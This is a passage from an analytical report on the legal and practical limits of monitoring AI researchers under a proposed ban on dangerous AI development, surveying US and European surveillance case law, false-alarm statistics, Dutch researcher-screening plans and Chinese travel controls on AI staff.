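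Tracking researchers' locations through their phones would therefore normally require a warrant for each of them, and having once worked on AI is not evidence of a crime. Agencies have sometimes avoided warrants by buying location data from commercial brokers. *Chatrie* concerned a compulsory demand, so a purchase would raise a different legal question.

Officials might instead ask a search engine for everyone who had looked up a banned training method. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* groups these keyword warrants with geofence warrants, because police use both to work back from data to a suspect. State courts have allowed some use of them. Colorado's highest court allowed evidence from one in 2023 because the police had acted in good faith. In 2025 Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy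 in unprotected Google searches. Fallon, a lawyer who writes on data privacy, cites that ruling as a sign of how aggressively some courts still apply the older doctrine. Among researchers, such a request would mostly identify people who had read about the method, including those checking whether the law allowed it.

### Inspecting a laboratory

Inspectors have more freedom in businesses that the government already regulates closely. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld surprise inspections of junkyards that dismantled cars. The Court required a substantial government interest, a need for warrantless inspections, and rules that limited when inspectors could come and what they could examine.

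The Court has kept this exception narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. The majority counted only four industries that the Court had treated as closely regulated: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. It noted that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

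Congress could require AI companies to hold a licence that made inspection a condition of doing business. Scher and colleagues point out that two government inspectors are stationed at each American commercial nuclear plant, and that slaughterhouses can't operate unless inspectors are present. Checking which experiments a laboratory ran would be similar to these inspections, but reading employees' messages to their doctors or union would go well beyond them. Congress could limit auditors to records of experiments and require a warrant for anything personal.

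Homes have stronger protection. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Court held that a housing inspector needed a warrant to enter a flat without the tenant's consent. But it let judges approve inspections of a whole area based on facts such as the age of the buildings, without suspicion of any particular household. A government might cite this precedent to justify inspecting home computers. It would probably fail, because the Court relied partly on housing inspections being impersonal and not aimed at finding evidence of crime.

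### Surveillance in the name of national security

The government might argue that the danger from AI is too great for ordinary warrants. The Nixon administration made a similar argument about domestic radicals. After a bomb damaged a CIA office in Ann Arbor, prosecutors admitted that agents had recorded one of the defendants on a wiretap that the Attorney General had approved without going to a judge. Judge Damon Keith ordered the government to disclose the recordings, and it appealed. In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), usually called the Keith case, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the president could not order such surveillance of domestic groups without a judge's approval. The Court warned that officials would be tempted to treat political dissent as a threat to security.

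The Court left open what rules should apply to foreign powers and their agents. Congress set those rules in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a secret court to approve surveillance of them. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and it can't rely on an American's protected speech alone to do so. In Keith, the Court also invited Congress to write looser rules for domestic security cases, but Congress has not. Surveillance of an American who develops an algorithm alone, with no foreign ties, therefore falls under ordinary criminal law.

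Researchers with foreign colleagues have less protection. In 2008 Congress let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target, and this collection also captured messages from Americans who wrote to them. The MIRI draft would give governments a strong reason to target foreign AI researchers, and many of their American co-authors' emails would be collected too.

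### False alarms in large and small groups

Suppose a government overcame these legal limits and used software to read the messages of 10 million people with some knowledge of AI. Ten of them are secretly doing banned research. The software catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would catch all ten or miss one, and it would flag about 10,000 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a violator is:

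(10 × 0.99) ÷ (10 × 0.99 + 9,999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

Only about one alarm in a thousand would be right. The table compares this with monitoring the 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies.

| People monitored | Violators among them | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 5 | 66% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
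| 5,000 | 0 | 5 | 0% |

Narrow monitoring produces few false alarms because it covers few people, but it catches violators only if they are among those people. That is likely if the government is looking for someone who took a company's algorithm to a new job, but unlikely if the danger is a brain-like method that a neuroscientist or a hobbyist might discover.

An alarm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right would also fall far short of probable cause, so it could not by itself justify a warrant for a closer look. A second test with the same accuracy would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about ten, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The mistakes would probably be related, since both tests would flag someone who studies efficient training for a permitted purpose.

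The assumed error rate is also optimistic. The software would have to distinguish banned research from legal work on the same subject, often from half-finished notes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people, investigators would face 100,000 false alarms. Even software that made no mistakes would have to read the messages of all 10 million people to find the ten doing banned research.

### Bostrom's "freedom tag"

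In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers the most extreme form of monitoring. He asks what would follow if some technology let small groups or individuals cause mass destruction. His hypothesis is that technology may reach a level at which civilisation is almost certain to be devastated unless governments become much better at preventing crimes in advance and at cooperating globally.

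In the thought experiment, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously sends encrypted video and sound to computers. If software detects signs of a dangerous act, "freedom officers" can look at the recording and intervene. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a news report on the paper, gives an estimated price of $140 per tag and says equipping everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's annual output. At that price, tags for 8 billion people would cost $1.1 trillion.

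If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of people each day, officers would have 8 million false alarms to review. At ten minutes each, that would take about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. A harder problem than staffing might be that strangers would watch 8 million innocent people a day, perhaps at home or in a doctor's surgery.

Bostrom did not recommend building the system. His paper presents protection from catastrophe as one reason for surveillance and global government, a reason that grows stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. It also discusses the dangers of both. A commenter in the discussion *The vulnerable world hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* predicted that journalists would still report the tag as a policy proposal, partly because Bostrom had estimated its cost.

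The main objection is that a government with such power could make itself impossible to remove, because it would hear citizens' first conversation about organising against it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of the paper, treats totalitarianism as a catastrophic risk in its own right. A participant in its discussion replied that Bostrom would agree, so the disagreement is largely about which catastrophe is more likely.

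Critics also doubt that many people want to destroy civilisation, and warn that intrusive policing could radicalise some who don't. The rarity of such people is less reassuring for AI than for weapons, because a researcher could build a dangerous system while trying to do something useful. Others would rather identify the most dangerous technologies early and restrict only those. That would spare most people from monitoring, if governments could recognise the danger before the technology spread.

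### How monitoring changes what people read and write

Monitoring can also affect people who are never investigated. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful conduct because they fear being watched or punished. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that the NSA collected internet communications on a huge scale. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people then became less willing to read about terrorism on Wikipedia.

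The study followed 48 English-language articles on subjects such as dirty bombs, chosen from a list of terms the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after, then compared their levels and slopes.

Monthly views fell immediately by more than 30%. Without the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza, the fall was just under 25%. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

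Part of the drop had nothing to do with terrorism, since traffic to all English Wikipedia articles fell by 15% at the same time. Penney therefore compared the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles with other groups. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26%, compared with 19% for articles about security agencies and 2% for articles about infrastructure. Neither of the smaller falls was statistically significant. After a correction for the similarity of traffic from one month to the next, the falls were 25% for the sensitive articles and 7% for those about security agencies. Depending on the comparison, views of the sensitive articles fell by 7 to 24 percentage points more.

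The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's work in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) objects that article views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the revelations. The Boston Marathon bombing in April could explain the peak. Salzberg also argues that combining 48 very different articles hid what happened to each, that the comparison groups had followed different trends from the start, and that data up to 2018 show no lasting decline.

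Salzberg was working for one side, but the objection about timing is strong, because a cause can't come after its effect. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study's careful methods but notes that it counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones, which could explain some of the downward trend. The evidence is therefore moderate for a brief chill and weak for a permanent one.

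Other research points to a modest effect too. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the revelations. The writers' group PEN surveyed more than 500 American writers in 2013, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance, though worried writers may have been more likely to reply.

Researchers under the MIRI draft would have more to fear than Wikipedia's readers, who faced no penalty for looking up dirty bombs. Some would probably abandon legal projects that resemble banned research, including work on AI safety. Studying how a model learns can help people make it safer, but it can also show them how to train it more efficiently. A scientist who expected to be interviewed about every such project might choose another subject.

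American courts seldom accept fear alone as grounds for a lawsuit. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's collection of information on civilian political activity because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific harm. It dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance on similar grounds in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Wikimedia lost in the trial court in December 2019 because it had not produced enough evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*. Secret reading of a researcher's emails would be harder to prove than a summons to an interview, because the researcher might never find out about it.

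## European human-rights limits on monitoring AI developers

A European researcher who suspected the government was reading her emails could get a court to hear her case more easily than an American could. European judges treat almost any monitoring as an interference with private life, then ask whether the government has justified it. That depends largely on how many people the measure covers, how much it reveals about them and who supervises the officials. A narrow scheme for monitoring AI developers could therefore be lawful in Europe, but scanning everyone's computer almost certainly would not be.

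### How the proportionality test works

Two courts apply the test. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including Britain and Turkey. People can complain to it after losing in their own country's courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg interprets the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter always binds the EU's institutions but binds the 27 member states only when they apply EU law.

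Neither court hears appeals from the other. Where both documents protect the same right, the Charter must give at least as much protection as the Convention. The Luxembourg court's rulings also have more immediate force. It can annul an EU law, and national judges must disregard national laws that conflict with EU law. The Strasbourg court can declare that a country has violated the Convention and order compensation, but the country must then change its own law, which can take years.

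Suppose a government wants to store an AI developer's emails. A court would ask four questions:

1. Does the measure interfere with a right? Storing emails does, even if nobody reads them, because Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence.
2. Does it have a legal basis? The law must be public and clear enough for people to foresee when officials may use the power.
3. Does it have a legitimate aim, such as national security or preventing crime?
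4. Is it necessary and proportionate? The government must show a pressing need. Judges consider whether a milder measure would have worked and what protects people against abuse.

The Charter adds that no law may destroy the "essence" of a right, however good its purpose.

Preventing an AI catastrophe would easily count as a legitimate aim. Governments usually lose surveillance cases on the second or fourth question, because the law is too vague or the safeguards are too weak. The Strasbourg court gives governments some leeway, which it calls the margin of appreciation and which is often wide on national security.

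### Intercepting messages

Roman Zakharov, the editor of an aviation magazine in St Petersburg, complained that Russian law made phone companies install equipment that let the security service listen to any call. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights allowed him to sue even though he could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls, because the surveillance was secret, it could affect any phone user, and people had no effective way to challenge it in Russia.

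The court then ruled for him unanimously. Russian law required a judge's approval for a wiretap, but officers could tap a line without showing the phone company any order, and judges seldom checked whether the police had grounds for suspicion. The ruling requires whoever authorises a wiretap to verify that there is reasonable suspicion against the person concerned, so having once worked on AI would not be enough.

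Intelligence agencies also collect messages in bulk, without suspecting each sender. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, campaigners and journalists challenged Britain's practice of copying traffic from internet cables and searching it with "selectors", such as email addresses. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the Strasbourg court accepted that a country may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats. But it required independent approval at the start, supervision during the operation and independent review afterwards.

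Britain's system failed because a government minister approved the warrants, the applications didn't describe the types of search terms to be used, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval. A government with better safeguards could probably search foreign traffic for discussion of a banned training method. The ruling gives less support to searching messages between people inside the country, since it describes bulk interception as mainly a tool for foreign intelligence.

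Zakharov applied to the court in 2006 and won nine years later. The British case took almost eight years, and Britain had replaced the law by the time it ended. A monitoring programme could therefore collect several years of researchers' messages before the court stopped it.

### Encrypted messages and stored records

Russia also tried to make the messaging service Telegram decrypt its users' messages. In 2017, the government listed Telegram as an "internet communication organiser", which obliged it to store communications (van ’t Schip and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024). The security service then demanded the means to decrypt the messages of six suspects. Telegram replied that it could not do this for end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a user who was not one of the six, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

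In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages disproportionate and the safeguards on stored messages inadequate. EDRi's *European Court of Human Rights confirms* (2024) stresses the court's point that weaker encryption could expose every user to indiscriminate surveillance. Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights, so the ruling matters mainly to other governments. Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) presents it as a warning to governments considering similar backdoors. The ruling doesn't prevent police with proper authorisation from breaking into one suspect's phone.

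Governments also want records of who contacted whom, when and from where. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled repeatedly on laws that require phone and internet companies to keep these records on all their users.

| Year | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Digital Rights Ireland* | Annulled an EU law requiring companies to keep everyone's records for six months to two years |
| 2016 | *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* | Barred member states from requiring general retention to fight crime |
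| 2020 | *La Quadrature du Net* | Allowed it for a limited time against a serious threat to national security |
| 2022 | *G.D. v. Garda Commissioner* | Refused to treat serious crime as a threat to national security |
| 2024 | *La Quadrature du Net* (second case) | Allowed retention of internet addresses to identify copyright infringers, under strict conditions |

Under the 2020 ruling, the threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body must be able to review the order. Governments may also require retention without such a threat for particular groups or places that objective evidence links to serious crime. The 2024 ruling is more permissive, but companies must keep the addresses separate from other records so that nobody can use them to reconstruct a person's private life.

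The European Court of Human Rights has taken a similar approach. Two days after finding a violation in *Podchasov*, it found another in *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, a case about retained communications records, according to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin.

### Monitoring and loyalty at work

A government might ask AI companies to do the monitoring themselves. At his employer's request, Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers and recorded his messages for about a week in 2007. When he denied using the account for personal messages, the company showed him a 45-page transcript, which included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life, and then dismissed him.

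In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Bărbulescu by 11 votes to six because the Romanian courts had not adequately protected his privacy. They should have asked whether he knew in advance that his employer might read his messages, why it needed to read them and whether less intrusive monitoring would have worked. An AI company could therefore log its engineers' experiments if it told them first and had good reason. Even a clear warning would not entitle it to read everything, because the court said that an employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to zero.

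The Convention also limits dismissals over political loyalty. Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a state school in Lower Saxony and belonged to the German Communist Party, which was legal. The authorities dismissed her in 1987 for breaking a civil servant's duty of loyalty to the constitution. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the court ruled by ten votes to nine that the dismissal violated her freedom of expression and association. Her job posed no security risk, nobody had accused her of indoctrinating pupils, and she had little chance of teaching elsewhere.

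A state laboratory that dismissed an AI researcher for campaigning against official policy would face the same objection, though it would have a stronger defence if she guarded the weights of a dangerous model. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the court accepted that Sweden could refuse a man a job at a naval museum because of a police file he was not allowed to read. Ten years later the Swedish government admitted that he had never been a security risk and compensated him.

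### Academic freedom

Article 13 of the Charter says that "the arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint" and that countries must respect academic freedom. The Convention has no such article, but the Strasbourg court protects academics' work under freedom of expression. Neither protection is absolute, and courts apply much the same proportionality test to restrictions on research as to surveillance.

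The leading case on Article 13 is *Commission v. Hungary* (2020). In 2017 Hungary required universities from outside Europe to teach in their home country too, and to operate under a treaty between that country and Hungary. The law effectively targeted the Central European University, which had moved its teaching to Vienna by the time the EU's Court of Justice ruled. The court held that academic freedom protects the institutions where people do research as well as what researchers say, and that Hungary had violated it.

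A ban that closed university laboratories studying learning algorithms would therefore interfere with Article 13 even if their staff could still publish. The government could try to justify the ban by citing the danger, but it would have to explain why it could not restrict particular experiments instead.

### The bird-flu paper

Europe's closest precedent for controlling the publication of a dangerous discovery is the case of Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. In September 2011 he announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. The US government had funded the work, and nobody accused the team of breaking laboratory rules.

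Fouchier sent his results to the journal *Science*. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, an American advisory board examined them and a similar paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, and recommended in December that both appear without details of the methods. The following March, the board accepted revised versions that included the details.

Some Dutch officials wanted to stop publication but had no law that allowed it. EU rules required a licence to export goods and technology with military uses, and the government applied them to the manuscript. According to UNODA (2021), the government thought it had no other instrument. Scientists called this censorship. Fouchier first refused to apply for a licence, then did so under protest. He could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life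 science research*. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus went to court to establish that scientists don't need export licences to publish. The EU rules exempt basic research, but on 20 September 2013 a court in Haarlem held that the exemption didn't apply because the team had a practical goal. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* pointed out that the ruling meant similar studies would need a licence too.

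In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem court's decision. It said the Haarlem court should never have considered the case, because the government had given Erasmus the licence and Erasmus therefore had nothing to sue about. It did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a researcher who followed the dispute, told The Trench that the courts had also not addressed the case of a paper in a Dutch journal that foreigners could read online. They also did not say whether a scientist would need a licence to give a talk or send an email.

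Soon after the appeal, the Dutch government said in a parliamentary answer that researchers must still check whether they need a licence before publishing. A scientist who wants to challenge the rule has no case if she gets the licence, and risks prosecution if she publishes without one. Suing before publishing could delay her paper for years.

A government could try the same approach with a paper on efficient AI training. The EU's list of controlled technology doesn't cover learning algorithms in general, but member states can require licences for other items for public security reasons. The author would argue that the work was basic research. That argument would work well for a neuroscientist studying how the brain learns, but poorly for an engineer trying to train a chatbot on a gaming graphics card.

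The Convention doesn't forbid such licences outright, but the Strasbourg court closely examines any restraint imposed before publication. In 1991 it ruled that Britain could not keep newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoirs, once the book was on sale in America. An order to suppress an algorithm would likewise lose its justification once someone had posted the algorithm abroad.

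### The Dutch plan to screen researchers

Robbert Dijkgraaf led the Dutch academy of sciences during the bird-flu dispute and objected strongly to the licence. In 2022, as education minister, he announced that the government would screen researchers in sensitive fields. His successor published a bill in April 2025.

The Dutch government's bill, the *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*, covers researchers, teachers, students and technical staff who would get access to sensitive technology at a university or research institute. Its list of technologies includes machine learning, general-purpose AI and reinforcement learning. Officials would check each person's criminal record, any sanctions against them and their links to foreign states trying to acquire the technology. They could use intelligence files and, where necessary, information about religion, health or sexual orientation. They would normally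 decide within four weeks but could take up to four more. They would destroy most of the data within two years but keep refusals for 15 years.

The bill exempts research that seeks fundamental knowledge without a specific application, although the government could remove the exemption for a given technology. It would therefore leave out many of the people who might discover a brain-like algorithm, along with everyone working at a company or at home.

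The Dutch government expected about 8,000 screenings a year, according to its *Screening for researchers wising to handle sensitive knowledge* (2025). Delft University of Technology calculated in its response to the bill that it alone would need about 3,500. Delta's *Further delay in screening scientists in sensitive fields* reports that the plan would have covered about 40% of researchers taking jobs in science and engineering.

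In *Zware lasten, schijn van veiligheid* (2025), whose title means "heavy burdens, false security", the Dutch universities called the bill unworkable and disproportionate. They made several objections:

- Research groups share laboratories and equipment, so a university might have to screen a whole faculty to protect one project.
- Most screenings would fall between May and September, and an eight-week wait could cost a student a place, a grant or a home.
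- Someone the Netherlands rejected could obtain the same knowledge through a partner university elsewhere in Europe.
- Officials might withhold the reasons for a refusal to protect intelligence sources, which would make it hard to appeal.

The universities said they were already turning away hundreds of researchers and doctoral candidates a year over security risks. They didn't reject government screening in principle, and suggested starting with researchers in a few clearly defined fields.

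The Dutch government gave up the broad version of its knowledge-security screening bill on 11 June 2026. In *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), education minister Rianne Letschert told parliament that this version was not effective, practicable or proportionate. The main obstacle was that nobody could say precisely which research needed protection, and the experts who might have done so were scarce. Privacy was less of an obstacle, since she thought the data protection authority's advice showed that the bill struck a good balance there.

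The Dutch governing parties had wanted to reduce the number of people screened by including only those from outside the EU, but Letschert said this would not stand up in court. Pascoe (2026) reports in *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped* that Dutch courts had already found it discriminatory to exclude Iranians from work that might involve missile technology. American export law uses nationality to keep screening small, but a European government can't easily do the same.

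Letschert is now studying a narrower scheme that would cover fewer technologies and might exclude students. Vox's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026) reports that she also wants to coordinate the rules for universities with those for companies, and hopes to tell parliament in spring 2027 whether the scheme is feasible. The academy of sciences and the national research funder welcomed the change but still see risks of unintended discrimination and harm to academic freedom. Leaving screening to universities has problems too. A RAND Europe report, described in Bergshoeff's *Kennisveiligheid* (2026), found that universities lack the knowledge to screen people on their own and that applicants can easily falsify a CV.

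### What the EU AI Act exempts

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates products more than research. It doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also doesn't cover research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model as an experiment without falling under the Act, as long as it never released the model or used it for anything else.

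The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it. An intelligence agency could use AI to search researchers' messages without complying with the Act, but the Convention would still apply.

The Charter's reach is harder to predict. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but the EU Court of Justice held in 2020 that the Charter applies when a government orders phone or internet companies to keep or hand over data, even for national security. If a government agency taps the cables itself, without requiring a company to do anything, only the Convention and the national constitution apply.

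### Four ways to monitor AI developers

A register of large training runs would probably be compatible with European human-rights law, because it would mainly concern companies, reveal little about anyone's private life and help officials find the most powerful models. The AI Act already requires something similar. A company planning to release a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

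The register could become unlawful if it published the names of individuals. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let anyone look up the owners of companies, because the authorities could fight money laundering without making that information public. The register could also become unlawful if its threshold were lowered enough to cover home computers. It would then record what private people do with their own machines, and the government would need much stronger evidence that a small training run was dangerous.

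Interviews with named researchers would probably comply with European human-rights law if they were voluntary and officials chose people for an objective reason, such as past work on a restricted method. Choosing them by nationality could lead to discrimination claims like those the Dutch government faced. Compulsory interviews are riskier because the Strasbourg court, like American courts, generally doesn't let prosecutors convict people using answers they were forced to give.

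The MIRI draft's plan to share all the information collected with the United States and China would raise more legal problems in Europe than the interviews themselves. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice stopped the EU from concluding an agreement to send airline passengers' data to Canada, because the agreement didn't limit the use of the data strictly enough. An agreement to send researchers' interviews to Chinese officials would be much harder to defend.

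A government that had evidence of banned work at particular laboratories would have a reasonable case for keeping records of whom their staff contacted, without the messages, for a few months. Bulk retention of these records for everyone with AI skills would normally breach European human-rights law, since most of these people have no connection to any offence.

The government might call AI a threat to national security and rely on the 2020 ruling, but it would have to show that the threat was genuine and at least foreseeable. A credible report that a group was close to training a forbidden system might satisfy the judges, but a survey of experts' fears about the coming decades probably would not. The exception is also temporary, so it is poorly suited to a halt that could last for decades. Storing the messages themselves would be even harder to justify, and *Podchasov* rules out weakening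 everyone's encryption to read them.

Scanning all personal devices would almost certainly breach European human-rights law, because it would examine the private files of hundreds of millions of people who are not suspected of anything. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice said that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. More accurate scanning or stricter judicial oversight would not fix that problem.

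A 2008 ruling by Germany's constitutional court shows what might be lawful instead. The court struck down a state law that let intelligence officers secretly search computers over the internet. It allowed such searches only where there was factual evidence of a concrete danger to something of overriding importance, such as a person's life or the foundations of human existence, and normally only with a judge's approval. A dangerous AI system would surely count as such a danger, but officials would need evidence about a particular person before searching a computer.

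## Travel, contact and publication controls in China and in democracies

A government that can't lawfully search researchers' computers could still try to stop the researchers from leaving the country. China does this with some people at its private AI companies. American and European courts would allow similar restrictions only on particular individuals. Taiwan and South Korea have laws on technology staff that are closer to China's practice.

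### Permission to travel

In early 2025, Chinese officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province began by advising leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, or that the United States would detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations.

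DeepSeek staff reportedly began handing in their passports in March of 2025 or 2026. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* gives the year as 2026, but also says it happened shortly after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out in January 2025. The stated reason was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. Employers sometimes present the arrangement as company policy and sometimes as government guidance.

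On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad. Its anonymous sources, quoted in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), said officials chose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. Before this, some engineers at private firms had to report their trips but did not necessarily have to wait for permission. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned companies.

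The Next Web reports that the May change extended passport surrender to more companies. The Bloomberg report mentions employers holding passports only at state-owned enterprises, so the evidence that other private firms collect passports is weaker than the evidence that they require approval for travel.

According to a second Bloomberg report, summarised in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), the controls expanded in September to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who also needed approval, even for short trips. It isn't clear whether this applies to every restricted person's family. Bloomberg's sources expected officials to add more people over time.

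Beijing has not confirmed any of this. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May, and Reuters could not immediately verify that month's report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). But the reports are consistent with one another, and the restrictions they describe would extend a practice that China has used on other scientists for years.

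### What Beijing has published

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued two relevant orders in the summer of 2026. Order 837, in force since 1 July, regulates Chinese investment abroad. Article 13, translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, bars investors from transferring prohibited technology by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training overseas. They need authorisation before transferring restricted technology in any of these ways.

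Some investors had treated these activities as a legal grey area, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the article closes that perceived loophole. Penalties under the order include fines, forced sales of investments and limits on future investment abroad, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. A Chinese company may still send an engineer to its Singapore office if she transfers no controlled technology, but it would be hard to prove what she did with her knowledge.

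Order 841 governs exit from and entry to China. The State Council approved it on 29 June and published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop a citizen from leaving if the citizen has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

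The article also covers people punished for passport fraud and people who endanger national security through illegal activities abroad. Their exit bans must last between six months and three years, but the article sets no time limit on the technology ban. Officials must give written reasons and explain how to challenge a ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could probably invoke the national security exception often for the technology ban, because that ban exists to protect security.

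Lawyers disagree about how much Order 841 changes. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026) says that the order creates no general system of exit approval and that officials may not stop people solely because of their job or employer. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (CISTEC, 2026), a note from a Japanese trade-security centre, finds a clear legal basis for exit bans on national security grounds even where nobody has broken an export rule. The wording of Article 4 supports Song and Guan's reading. But a law in force since 2013 already lets government departments stop any citizen whose departure may endanger national security or interests.

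Chinese authorities had already restricted travel before the new order in the case of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion, and the Chinese government demanded in April 2026 that Meta undo the deal. While officials investigated the purchase, they barred two of the co-founders from leaving China, according to the *Financial Times*. A researcher who has emigrated therefore takes a risk by visiting China.

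China's internet regulator says the border rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities and that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, replied that officials can define such activities vaguely and change the definition easily, and that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only from individual cases. By 6 November, Timewell (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology ban.

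Beijing has openly claimed the power to keep people in the country if they break technology-export rules. It hasn't said that AI staff who have broken no rule need permission to take a holiday abroad, and Order 841 gives no basis for requiring it. Officials may instead be relying on the 2013 law, or on the State Secrets Law, which requires people whose jobs involve secrets to get approval for foreign travel and continues to restrict them for a time after they leave those jobs.

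### Contacts and publications

Chinese rules on foreign contacts mostly apply to people and organisations that the state considers sensitive. The Ministry of State Security's 2021 regulations require organisations on a list drawn up by the ministry to brief staff before they go abroad and interview them when they return. The ministry doesn't publish the list, so outsiders can't tell which AI companies are on it.

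Companies may also avoid foreigners without a specific order. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology firms declined to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. Observers saw the refusals as part of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. But the visit also came just as the United States was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models, which would have been a good reason to decline.

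Review before publication seems to be the weakest of China's controls on private AI research. The State Secrets Law requires government bodies and other organisations it covers to check information for secrets before releasing it, and a university laboratory with a military contract would have to comply. But China has published no rule requiring private AI companies to submit every paper to the state. DeepSeek released R1's weights with a paper on its training methods in January 2025. *Nature* published a fuller account that September, six months after the company's staff reportedly began handing in their passports.

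### Why China can do this

Keeping someone's passport is a simple way to stop them from travelling, and it needs no judge's decision. Song and Guan, writing about public officials, distinguish this from a formal exit ban. An employee who ignores the employer's travel rules has generally committed an internal offence, while border officers act only on a formal ban. An engineer who had not handed over her passport might therefore get through the airport, but she could lose her job, and officials could issue a formal ban before her next trip.

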